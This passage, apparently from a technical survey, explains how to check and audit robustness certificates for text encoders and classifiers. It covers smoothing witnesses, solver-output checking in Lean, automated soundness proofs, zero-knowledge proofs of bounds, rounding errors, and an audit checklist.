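A witness from randomized smoothing usually contains vote counts. With 750 votes out of 1,000 and α = 0.001, a checker can recompute the lower bound of 0.705, subtract the shift and confirm that the result is above one half. But it can't verify from these numbers that anyone drew 1,000 random copies.

An operator can cheat by repeating the certification with different random numbers until a run produces a false certificate, then publishing only that run. Every number in the record will be genuine. If each run has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a false certificate, an operator who does 1,000 runs has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one.

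Koomullil lists independent sampling among the assumptions that mathematics can't remove. His remedy is a log that commits the operator to the random seed, the number from which a program generates all its random choices. He treats the log as evidence for the assumption, not proof of it.

For masked copies, the seed determines every mask, so a checker with the encoder can reproduce the whole run. But the operator must not be able to choose a favorable seed. One solution is for the operator to publish the hashes of the query, the encoder and the settings, then derive the seed from those hashes and a public random number that appears later, so the operator gets only one attempt.

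A checker can also rerun a random sample of the copies. In the three-word example with 1,000 copies, 720 votes were too few for a certificate but 735 would be enough, so an operator would have to falsify only 15 votes. Rerunning 100 random copies would miss all 15 about 20 percent of the time, and rerunning 300 would miss them about 0.5 percent of the time. When there are only 190 possible copies, rerunning all of them is simpler.

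### Checking a solver's output with TorchLean

Deterministic bounds involve no sampling, but the programs that compute them are large and complicated. One approach is to let such a program search for a proof and have a much smaller program check it. TorchLean's *Verification Certificates* documents such a checker for α,β-CROWN, a solver that splits the input region into boxes and bounds the network's output on each.

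The solver exports a file with the limits of every final box, the lower bounds it computed there and the thresholds these have to exceed. Lean then checks three things:

- every box lies inside the overall region;
- every box marked as verified has at least one lower bound above its threshold;
- the dimensions and other entries in the file are consistent.

Lean doesn't check that the lower bounds are correct. If the solver wrongly reports a bound of 0.1 where the network's output can fall to −0.2, the file still passes. TorchLean states this limitation and distinguishes three levels of confidence. The current checker provides the first level, where Lean checks that the file is consistent. At the second, Lean would recompute the bounds and compare them. At the third, it would also check that the method of computing them is sound.

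The documented checks also don't require the boxes to cover the whole region. An earlier section proved a small network safe by dividing the range of x₁, from 0.2 to 0.5, at 0.275 and 0.35. If the solver left out the middle box, the other two would still pass because they lie inside the region. If it left out the last one, the region would shrink, because the exporter computes the region from the boxes. The checker should instead take the region from the declared substitution set and confirm that the boxes cover it.

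Two more checks are necessary before a later step can rely on such a file. The format has no entry that identifies the network, so a witness would have to include the hashes. Also, a box passes if any one bound is above its threshold. This is correct for a single similarity score, but a label with several rivals must score higher than all of them, so each rival needs its own certificate.

### Proving that the rules are sound

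Another approach is to prove once that a certifier's rules are sound for every network. Researchers usually write such proofs by hand, which is slow and requires expert knowledge. In *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) automate them with a tool called ProveSound.

The developer describes the certifier in a small special-purpose language, giving the rule that turns bounds on each operation's inputs into bounds on its output. ProveSound then uses a solver to search for values that satisfy the input bounds but violate the output bounds. The rule is sound if no such values exist, and any that do exist show the developer where it fails.

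The rule for a ReLU is a simple example. In the small network, where the input z ranges from −0.1 to 0.6, the upper line is (6/7)(z + 0.1). Suppose a developer forgets the constant and writes (6/7)z. At z = 0.6 the ReLU gives 0.6 but the line gives only about 0.51, so the solver would find a violation.

Verifying a rule is difficult because networks can have any shape and size. Singh and colleagues use a symbolic network instead of building whole ones. It represents any part of a network that a rule could apply to, with unknown values in place of the weights. This lets them verify rules for networks with any number of layers and millions of parameters in each.

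ProveSound checks the mathematical rules, not the code, and large, widely used programs such as auto_LiRPA can still implement a correct rule incorrectly. ProveSound also doesn't apply to smoothing, so it could not have found the errors in the published theorems of *RobustMask* or the masked-inference method by Moon and colleagues.

### Proving a bound without revealing the weights

A company may want to prove that its encoder is robust but keep the weights secret. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else, makes this possible in principle. In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) built PANDA, a system that does this for bounds from CROWN, the backward method described earlier.

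The model's owner first runs CROWN as usual, then publishes commitments to the weights and all intermediate results. These commitments fix the numbers without disclosing them. The owner then proves that the committed numbers satisfy the relations that CROWN requires.

The proof only has to show that the chosen linear bounds are valid, without repeating the search for good ones. For a ReLU, checking the upper line at the two ends of the range is enough. For S-shaped functions such as tanh, PANDA checks each line at four points, because the gap between the line and the curve is smallest either at an end of the range or where their slopes match, which happens at no more than two points.

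The table shows average times on one processor core. All the networks use ReLU except the last.

| Network | CROWN alone | Creating the proof | Checking it | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical queries, 2 layers of 128 | 0.00013 s | 23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB |
| Robot questions, 2 layers of 128 | 0.00014 s | 20 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB |
| Handwritten digits, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.44 s | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
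| The same with tanh | 0.46 s | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

The largest networks have 2.9 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an earlier system for private fairness proofs could handle. Checking a proof for them takes more than 20 times as long as running CROWN, so a checker who is allowed to see the weights is better off running CROWN.

The two text classifiers come from Casadio and colleagues. CROWN certified 54 of 100 medical tests and only three of 100 robot tests, and PANDA produced proofs for all the certified tests. Like the earlier proofs for these classifiers, PANDA's proofs leave out the encoder.

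PANDA can prove upper limits on any weighted sum of a network's outputs. A dot product with a stored document vector is such a sum, so a proof could show that the similarity never falls below 0.75. But the encoder would have to be a plain feed-forward network, because the published method has no rules for attention. BERT-base also has about 110 million parameters, nearly 40 times as many as the largest network tested.

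The privacy is also limited, because the number and size of the layers, the input and the permitted change are all public. To keep the code simple, Zhong and colleagues timed versions of the building blocks that don't hide the weights, and estimate that the private versions would slow the prover by only a small factor. A user also needs evidence that the live system runs the committed weights. Otherwise the company could prove that one model is robust and answer queries with another.

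PANDA has to round all numbers to integers, with 14 bits of precision in most of the tests. The rounding changed CROWN's final bounds by at most 0.3 percent for the text classifiers and by 6.3 percent for the largest tanh network. Zhong and colleagues have not proved that the rounded calculation is sound, so a valid proof shows only that the rounded numbers satisfy the required equations and inequalities. They say that Azkaban, another system from 2026, does account for rounding, but that its proofs are slower and larger.

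### Rounding errors

Rounding can affect a witness in three places: in the program that computes the bound, in the stored numbers and in the encoder itself.

The standard remedy for rounding error is outward rounding. The program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the true value stays between them. Suppose a program keeps two decimal places and the true drift bound is 0.094. Ordinary rounding gives 0.09, which would wrongly pass a check that allows drift up to 0.09. Outward rounding gives 0.10, which fails. Real programs keep many more digits, but a deep network involves millions of operations, and each can add a small error.

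The second kind of error arises when a program rounds the numbers for storage. Koomullil rounds embeddings to fractions and adds an allowance for the error to the squared drift bound. The allowance is easy to underestimate. If a program rounds 768 coordinates to four decimal places, each embedding moves by at most 0.0014, so the distance between two embeddings changes by at most 0.0028. If the computed drift is 0.08, the true drift could be up to 0.0828, so the squared bound has to rise from 0.0064 to about 0.00686, an increase of 0.00046. Adding only the square of 0.0028 would raise it by 0.000008.

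A program can avoid this error by recording exact fractions, because every ordinary floating-point number is a fraction with a power of two as its denominator. This makes the record larger, and some embeddings may fail Koomullil's requirement that their length be at most 1, because an encoder that scales its output to length 1 often produces a slightly longer vector. The checker could allow for this by using a limit of, say, 1.000001 and increasing the similarity bound by the same factor.

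The third kind is the hardest to remove. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the encoder in use rounds after every operation. Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates apply to the exact mathematical network, not to a deployed one that uses 32-bit numbers. They rechecked most of their certificates with outward rounding, relying on one measured assumption about the math library. The recheck makes those bounds reliable for the exact network, but it doesn't show how much the deployed network differs from it.

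The order of operations can also change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format can't store the last digit. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order depending on how many texts they process at once, so the same query can have slightly different embeddings from one run to the next.

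Running every variant through the deployed encoder avoids most of this, since the measured distances already include its rounding. The bound is then exact for the hardware and settings used in the test. If these can change, the operator needs a limit on how far the change can move any embedding, and has to add twice that limit to R because both embeddings in a distance can move. With R = 0.08 and a margin of 0.09, each embedding may move by just under 0.005.

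## Judging whether a certificate is worth relying on

A witness can pass all the checks in the previous section and still be of little use. The encoder may ignore most of the query's meaning, or the substitution set may contain hardly any texts. A few tests can reveal such problems, and most only require running the encoder.

### Attack inside the declared set

Suppose the witness gives a drift bound of 0.08 for the 20-word query. An auditor can test the bound by searching the permitted variants for one whose embedding moves by more than 0.08. If there is one, the certificate is false, even if the document still passes the threshold. This search is most useful for bounds from intervals, linear relaxation or smoothing. If the bound comes from encoding every variant, the auditor can repeat the calculation instead.

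The attack has to use the same encoder, synonym table and limit on replacements as the certificate. Two of the three attacks that Bouri and colleagues used don't, because they take words from the lexical databases WordNet and HowNet. An attack that succeeds with a word outside the certificate's table doesn't refute the certificate, and one that fails with such words is only weak evidence for it.

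If the certificate covers a smoothed model, the auditor has to attack the model's vote, using enough randomized copies of the text that the result doesn't flip by chance. Texts with narrow margins are the best place to start, since successful attacks on the certified network of Jia and colleagues were mostly on reviews it had classified with low confidence.

The gap between attacked and certified accuracy shows how loose the certificates may be. Xie and Alanwar attacked their film-review models with synonyms from the declared set, trying the most influential words first and then searching for damaging combinations.

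| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Normal | 87.9% | 50.3% | 0% |
| Convolutional | Normal | 89.8% | 48.0% | 0% |
| Convolutional | Certified | 82.3% | 67.7% | 52.8% |
| Average of word vectors | Certified | 83.4% | 66.0% | 59.7% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the last two columns, apart from sampling error due to running the attack on only 100 reviews. For the normally trained Mamba model, it could be from 0 to about 50 percent. A genetic search on 200 reviews found no failures that the simpler attack had missed. This suggests that loose bounds explain much of the gap, but only an exhaustive check could show whether they do.

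If accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy, the auditor should check whether the attack finished. In *CERT-ED*, the Clare attack left accuracy on satirical news unchanged, at 93.2 percent with deletion and 91.2 percent with masking. *CERT-ED* explains that all of these attacks timed out, and it counts a timeout as a failed attack.

### Give the certifier inputs that should fail

An auditor can also test the program that issues the certificates. *SoundnessBench* (2024) provides a benchmark for this, with 206 hidden counterexamples. Its networks are trained to give wrong answers at chosen points and robust answers almost everywhere else, so that ordinary attacks will miss those points. Many verifiers run a quick attack before they compute any bounds, and that attack would find an easy counterexample before the bounds were tested.

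In the version of the benchmark for *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every test case had a counterexample, so a verifier that reported a successful proof probably had a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) kept the benchmark and added a residual network. The networks contain only simple layers such as convolutions and ReLUs, so a verifier that passes could still have a faulty rule for attention or layer normalization.

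For a text encoder, an auditor can build similar cases from short queries. By checking every variant, the auditor might find a query for which only one of the 12,320 variants pushes the similarity below the threshold. A sound certifier must not certify that query.

An auditor needs many non-robust inputs to test sampled certificates, because α permits occasional errors. At α = 0.001, five or more false certificates among 1,000 such inputs would occur by chance less than 0.5% of the time, so an auditor who finds that many should suspect a fault in the proof, the code or the sampling.

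Widely used tools need this testing too. Xie and Alanwar had to close two soundness gaps in auto_LiRPA before using it. They also tested their own rounding checks by removing each error allowance from the code in turn, and the tests caught every removal.

### Rule out trivial robustness

A model that gives every text the same vector or label is trivially robust, but its certified accuracy can still look respectable. After standard certified training, Xie and Alanwar's LSTM and GRU models predicted a single class. Their clean and certified accuracy were both 47.4 percent, the share of reviews in that class. With an endless context in front of the review, the GRU still had 47.4 percent, while the convolutional network, whose predictions did depend on the review, had 39.1 percent.

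Averaging over training runs can hide constant classifiers. In a second form of training, three GRU runs had an average clean accuracy of 63.1 percent and an average certified accuracy of 33.3 percent. Two of the runs were constant classifiers, with certified accuracies of 52.6 and 47.4 percent. The third had 89.4 percent clean accuracy but no certificates, so the averages describe none of the three runs.

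For part of their analysis, Xie and Alanwar excluded models that had clean accuracy below 55 percent or predicted the same class more than 80 percent of the time. This rule suits data with two classes of similar size. If 95 percent of messages are legitimate, a filter that lets everything through has 95 percent certified accuracy, so the auditor should check each class separately.

For an encoder without labels, the auditor can instead compare R with the typical distance between unrelated queries. If unrelated queries are usually 1.2 apart, an R of 0.08 is small. If the encoder places all texts within 0.1 of each other, the same R is most of the distance that can separate two texts. Every similarity is then at least 0.995, so every document passes a threshold of 0.75.

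The substitution set can also be trivial, containing only the original text. In an early study of models that read single bytes, Xie and Alanwar certified about 60 percent of reviews against small changes to every byte's vector. They then found in an audit that the permitted change was about 200 times smaller than the distance between any two bytes' vectors, so the certificates covered no altered text. Similarly, if none of the words in a query have entries in the synonym table, the certificate covers only the original query. The auditor should therefore count the texts in each set and read some of them.

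### Test whether changes of meaning move the vector farther

Suppose changing "Paris" to "Rome" moves the query's embedding by 0.06, less than the 0.08 that the certificate allows for synonyms. The similarity to a document about flights from Paris then stays at or above 0.78, so the system accepts that document for the Rome query too. The certificate is correct, but the encoder can't distinguish a harmless rewording from a different request.

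Koomullil calls the desired property selective sensitivity. To test it, the auditor encodes a list of harmless rewordings and a list of changes of meaning. The test requires a positive selective gap, measured in squared distances, which means that even the nearest change of meaning lies farther from the original than the farthest rewording. A single badly placed variant makes the test fail, and longer lists can only make it harder to pass.

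#### The pilot with short queries

Koomullil tested the condition on 209 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Most of the questions had 10 to 20 tokens. For each question, GPT-5 wrote 25 variants that kept the meaning and 15 that changed it, and three other language models judged whether each variant was in the right group. The encoders were OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, from 2024, and the older open model all-mpnet-base-v2.

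The condition held for 30 percent of the questions with OpenAI's encoder and 20 percent with the open one. Koomullil had set targets of 80 and 60 percent in advance. He attributes the shortfall to these encoders representing short queries mainly by their wording. A negation changes only a word or two, while a rewording may restructure the whole sentence.

The results for OpenAI's encoder depended strongly on the type of edit:

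| Rewording | Change of meaning | Condition met |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing, capitals or punctuation | Different name | 96.7% |
| Synonyms | Different name | 91.3% |
| Spacing, capitals or punctuation | Negation | 86.5% |
| Word order | Different name | 86.1% |
| Free paraphrase | Different name | 84.7% |
| Synonyms | Negation | 83.6% |
| Word order | Different attribute, such as a date | 45.5% |
| Free paraphrase | Different attribute, such as a date | 45.0% |

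Every row is well above the overall 30 percent, partly because each one compares fewer variants and so has fewer chances to fail. Koomullil calls this breakdown exploratory because he had not planned it before the pilot. For a certificate about synonyms, the most relevant figure is 53 percent, the share of questions in which every synonym variant stayed closer to the original question than any variant that changed the meaning. A flight search depends on dates as well as names, so good results for names alone aren't enough.

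#### The pilot with long paragraphs

The second pilot used 64 paragraphs from the same dataset instead of questions. Their median length was about 110 tokens. The condition held for all 64 with OpenAI's encoder and for 63, or 98 percent, with the open one. Every combination of edit types also reached at least 98 percent. With only 64 paragraphs, the 95 percent confidence intervals extend down to 94.4 percent for OpenAI's encoder and 91.6 percent for the open one.

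The gap is surprisingly large, since changing one date in a long paragraph should move the embedding less than changing one in a short question. The median gap was 0.39 for OpenAI's encoder, so in a typical paragraph the nearest change of meaning had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.81 to the original. For free paraphrases against changed attributes, the corresponding limit was 0.77. GPT-5 may have widened the gap by altering more than one detail or returning texts of a different length. Koomullil has published the pilot data, so an auditor can read the variants before relying on this result.

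The judges agreed closely in the first pilot. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was at least 0.887 for every pair. But language models can make the same mistakes, and one of the judges, GPT-5-mini, came from the same family as the generator. People should check a sample, especially in fields where a small difference in wording matters. The results also cover only the listed variants, two encoders and one dataset.

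#### Predicting changes in the top ten

Koomullil also tested whether the drift bound R could predict which rewordings change the ten highest-ranked documents. He set R to the largest drift among 70 percent of a query's rewordings and tested it on the rest. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.13 with both encoders for short queries, and 0.15 and 0.14 for long paragraphs.

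The design of the test may explain most of this. With 25 rewordings, R is the largest of about 17 drifts, and a new rewording would drift farther than all 17 about once in 18 times. If the test predicts a change only when a rewording's drift exceeds R, it predicts one in about 6 percent of cases. With OpenAI's encoder, the top ten changed in 81 percent of cases, so F1 would be about 0.13 even if every predicted change were correct.

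A fairer test would compare R with each query's margin in the ranking. It would probably certify few of these queries, since a single rewording that changes the top ten rules out a certificate. If 81 percent of the rewordings change the top ten, it can stay the same under every rewording for at most about 19 percent of the queries. For long paragraphs, the top ten changed in 63 percent of cases with OpenAI's encoder and 73 percent with the open one, so passing the selective-sensitivity test did not make the rankings stable.

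### Comparing published numbers

Certified accuracies from different papers often measure different things. The table shows four results for one method, interval training of a convolutional network, on the IMDB dataset. In all four, every word with a substitute could change.

| Reported by | Declared substitutes | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 | 79.7% |
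| Jia and colleagues | Up to eight neighbours, with a language-model filter | 74.2% |
| *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* | Jia and colleagues' table | 68.6% |
| Xie and Alanwar | Up to eight neighbours within a fixed distance | 52.8% |

The four results differ by up to 27 points although the method is the same. A new method that certified 75 percent would beat three of them and lose to the fourth, so the comparison would not show whether it is any better. Even with the same table, the second and third results are almost 6 points apart. Training may explain much of these differences. For example, the certified accuracy of Xie and Alanwar's minGRU-type model rose from 52 to about 75 percent between their two training studies.

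A certificate that covers more edits can still cover a smaller share of the text if the text is longer. In *CERT-ED*, the median certificate covers two edits for AG News, about 5 percent of an average article, and eight edits for satirical news, about 2 percent of an average article.

The type of change matters too. For unreliable news, deletion and masking both have a median of six, but deletion's six edits cover about 2,700 times as many texts as masking's six replacements. Counting texts makes the two methods comparable, but a larger count isn't always more useful, because nearly all of the roughly 10³⁸ texts covered by the six edits are nonsense, whereas the query's 12,321 texts are wordings someone might use.

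Confidence levels also differ. In the earlier three-word example, 720 votes out of 1,000 were too few for a certificate at α = 0.001, but they are enough at α = 0.05, the level used in *CERT-ED*.

Finally, the auditor should check which texts the percentage covers. For example, the accuracies under attack that Bouri and colleagues report cover only texts that the network had already classified correctly.

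The safest comparison runs both methods on the same texts with the same substitution set, text lengths, training budget and α.

### A short audit list

Koomullil recommends his certificates for systems in which a mistake costs roughly ten times as much as the check. An auditor of such a system can run the following tests in order, using texts from its real users.

| Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
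| 1. Search the declared set for the largest drift | A permitted text moves farther than R |
| 2. Run the certifier on inputs with known damaging variants | It certifies them more often than α permits |
| 3. Count the texts in each set and read a sample | Most sets contain only the original, or the sample includes changes of meaning |
| 4. Check the predictions for each class, or the distances between unrelated texts | One label dominates, or unrelated texts lie almost as close together as R |
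| 5. Encode changes of meaning that matter to the users | One moves the vector less than a harmless rewording |
| 6. Compare R with the margins of real decisions | R exceeds most of the margins |
| 7. Rerun any competing method under the same conditions | Its advantage disappears |

If either of the first two tests fails, the certificate or the certifier is wrong, and the operator should stop using it until someone finds the cause. If one of the other tests fails, the certificate may still be true, but the operator needs a better substitution set, encoder or method before relying on it.
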